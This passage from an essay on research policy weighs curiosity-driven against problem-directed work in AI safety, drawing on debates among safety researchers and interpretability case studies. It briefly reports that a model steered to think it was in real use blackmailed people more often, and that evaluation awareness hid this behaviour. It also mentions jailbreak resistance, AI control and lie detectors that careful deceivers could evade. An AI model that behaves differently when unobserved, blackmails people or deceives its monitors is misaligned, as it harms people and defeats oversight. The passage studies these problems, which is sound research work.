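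Five of the eight 2026 tools go back to undirected research, which is compatible with Shlegeris's figure. Tracing a tool's ancestors shows only where the idea began. In a value-weighted estimate, credit also has to go to the people who restated the idea as a safety question and adapted it, nearly all of whom were safety researchers.

A single total for the outside contribution can also hide a gap in one part of safety. One reader pointed out that some parts can substitute for one another, while others are all necessary. A system that reads every input correctly can still pursue the wrong goal, and no amount of outside work on robustness would fix that.

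Another reader, whose name isn't shown, expected outside help to thin out. The reader distinguished building up a field, through general tools and good practices, from solving a particular problem within it. General progress helps with every nearby problem at first, but as the field grows and branches, a smaller share of its work helps with any problem that isn't one of its main interests. On this view, academia may already have contributed a lot to alignment, but its contribution per paper will fall unless alignment becomes a main interest.

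That condition has partly come true, since most conference papers on safety in 2026 had no known tie to a safety organization. But these papers are about safety, so they are evidence that more people are deliberately working on it and don't show how much other research helps by accident.

The kind of problem probably matters too. One reply to Shlegeris suggested that progress on deep mathematical or philosophical questions often comes from people with academic freedom who happen to know the right things. In a huge engineering project, only its engineers can know what would make the system safe. The Wright brothers, for example, could not have said much about the safety of a modern jet.

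### From the record to a research policy

Even if Leech is right that outsiders contribute as much as the dedicated community or more, alignment researchers may still need to explain how their work will help. Outsiders' past contributions don't by themselves show what alignment researchers should do next.

In Leech's illustration, 90,000 academics do the work of 470 dedicated researchers, so the average academic contributes about 0.5% as much to safety. The total is large only because there are so many academics. A funder who moved one person from alignment to a randomly chosen topic in academic AI would expect to lose more than 99% of that person's contribution, and moving them to one of the relevant neighboring topics would lose 80%. Taken at face value, Leech's estimate is therefore an argument for reading academic work and for recruiting academics. Kovařík similarly argued that if academic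 work has to be discounted very heavily, getting academics to do it for the right reasons could bring huge gains.

Averages can mislead here, because someone defending curiosity-driven research would not choose topics at random. But they would then be claiming to know which topics are promising, and others can ask them why.

It also matters whether mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Safety researchers could use sparse coding and chain-of-thought prompting even though safety funders paid for neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curiosity-led project has a 4% chance of producing a safety tool and a project on a stated problem has a 2% chance. If the chance that someone else would have done the work in time is 75% for the first project and 10% for the second, funding the first adds 1 percentage point to the chance of getting a tool, and funding the second adds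 1.8. If mainstream researchers neglect the first topic too, so that the chance of someone else doing that work is also 10%, funding it adds 3.6 points.

The answer therefore depends on the topic. A reader who deployed AI models in hospitals said that every large company doing so struggles with robustness, which gives them a strong commercial reason to solve it. There is no similar commercial reason to explain what intelligence is. Outsiders also may not do work that they have the means to do. Transformer points out that less than ten years ago a university lab could have afforded to train a language model, because training took only a handful of graphics processors, yet the breakthroughs behind GPT came from OpenAI in 2018.

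The last premise is that undirected work by safety researchers yields as much as undirected work by outsiders. It may yield more, since a researcher who worries about deceptive models is likely to notice when a result bears on deception. It may also yield less, because safety researchers will explore a much smaller range of ideas. They number a few hundred, have similar training and read the same forums, whereas the successes on record came from tens of thousands of people following different interests in several disciplines over several decades.

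*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a little direct evidence from inside the field. It describes how members of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic take a question that interests them and try things until they understand it. The correction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without increasing blackmail, so a researcher who had set out only to remove those mentions could have stopped before discovering the problem.

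Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found that the main direction of variation in the activations they were studying seemed to track how much the model was behaving as that character. They could then test whether holding the model at the assistant end of that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but don't help much in reaching it.

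The DeepMind team uses the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for objective tasks, while Lindsey, whose team did the work, uses it to argue for exploring first. Both have a point, since the question came from curiosity and the result mattered because a test had stopped working. But these two successes come from one team of five people and were picked because they succeeded. The DeepMind team also attributes them to unusually good judgment and to early access to new models, in which almost any investigation finds something. It doubts that many of its readers have either advantage.

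### Curiosity inside alignment

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind team's advice with a story about the telescope. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, first told it at a December 2025 workshop that had asked for his opinion of the advice. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles, a practical product that changed people's lives. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own and improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He used it to show the Venetian Senate distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

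Bau divides his lab's research into three parts. The first is adversarial and tries to catch models whose output differs from what they internally represent, the second is about helping people learn from AI, and the third is scientific and concerns what thinking is. He considers the second the most important, but in this talk he defends the third, arguing that AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and one they can take apart.

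A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious. He had struggled for years with whether the Earth moves, and hoped the telescope would help answer that question. Bau agreed, revised the text and said he did not mean to recommend "idle random musings", since some questions matter more than others. His revised position is that researchers may choose a question for its depth without showing that the answer will be useful.

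The story also supports Bau less than it seems to. In it, craftsmen with a practical aim made an instrument that scientists then used, whereas the claim about safety tools is that research done out of curiosity gives practical people instruments. Bau's goal is also partly different, because he thinks these questions deserve answers even if the answers have no practical use. Someone with that goal and someone trying to prevent a catastrophe within ten years can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to fund.

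Richard Ngo, who wrote the comment about Newton and Darwin under the DeepMind team's post, shares the second goal. In the discussion that followed, he said some alignment work mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and some takes an engineering approach to making models better aligned. He wants more of what he calls science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize before relying on it. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.

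He objects to choosing projects by their expected impact over ten years, but he does not argue that researchers may do whatever interests them. He thinks they should try to understand intelligence, which is a stated problem, though a very large one.

Another participant, who broadly shared Ngo's view of how science advances, was wary of encouraging even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Some safety problems are hard for outsiders to see, and research that doesn't account for them could do net harm.

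### Work on stated problems

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches. He thinks they can substantially reduce the risk and that some could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could be sure of that in advance. His examples include monitoring written reasoning and AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a lot of what most people would call science. Shlegeris holds a similar view. In a passage Ngo quoted, he says he spends most of his time on measures that AI companies could take on a low budget.

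Shah and Ngo disagree about the total effect of such measures. Ngo accepts that engineering work may reduce the risk, but only with luck he would rather not depend on, and he thinks it can easily do harm. Shah accepts that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agrees that the scientific part is less likely to. He still expects the total effect to be clearly positive.

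The history of the tools gives Shah some support. Probes and the monitoring of written reasoning are partial measures, and developers use them without a theory of intelligence. Singular learning theory, which comes closest to the principled account Ngo asks for, has not yet led to a tool. But this comparison favors methods that are quick to apply. Ngo is worried about systems that don't exist yet, so he could be right even if monitors work on today's models.

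Focusing on stated problems can also disappoint. Researchers carefully described the problems of side effects and value learning in 2015 and 2016, but most of the techniques they hoped for did not follow.

### Exploring under checks

The DeepMind team recommends a middle course for projects driven by curiosity. It asks researchers to set a time limit and end with a proxy task. It also asks them to start in a setting that looks useful for several reasons, such as bad behavior in a deployed model or the computation of a model that reasons at length, and to stop every few days to work out their main finding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the advice appeared, Nanda says that a few case studies strongly influenced his thinking.

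The proxy task can be as simple as a falsifiable prediction, but it should not depend on interpretability vocabulary. Showing that a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to represent test awareness.

In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a model before and after this training, token by token, and found few large differences. Many came at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", in which the trained model reconsidered its reasoning. When given that word, the original model could continue quite well. They guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. In a test that nobody had planned at the start, they let the original model write and used the trained one only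 to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

This is much less demanding than requiring researchers to explain in advance how a project will make AI safe. The team lets people extend an exploration if they see signs of progress, and suggests longer periods for topics such as new network designs, where each experiment takes longer. Its members disagree about how much undirected exploration the field needs. The team won't accept an exploration that continues for months without a deliberate decision to extend it.

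Both skeptics and supporters criticize the advice. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research takes resources that simpler methods don't need, yet has to beat those methods on a metric. The work that survives is the work that beats them, which may not be the work that produces understanding. The paper recommends committing fully to one aim or the other. *balancing rigor and utility* supports the change of course but warns that the harder researchers optimize a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. The DeepMind team gives the same warning. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives with care.

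The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the team also accepts predictions that only test understanding, and these don't have to outperform anything. The second has no general solution, so the team keeps asking how the test might fail to reflect the goal and replaces the test when it does.

The choice of setting may exclude more than the time limit does. The team doesn't count toy models or very small language models as useful settings, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems, and it holds projects that use them to a higher standard. Power's discovery of grokking and Nanda's own analysis of it both used toy models. Work on grokking has produced no safety tools, which supports the restriction, but it taught researchers about reverse-engineering networks, which counts against it.

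Most of the nine findings would have had a result to show at a check of this kind. Olshausen and Field's patterns matched cells in the visual cortex, Mikolov's word vectors completed analogies, and written reasoning raised scores in mathematics. Nobody recorded how many weeks each of these results took. Requiring a use in AI safety at the check would have stopped nearly all of the findings, since the median time to a first such use was ten years.
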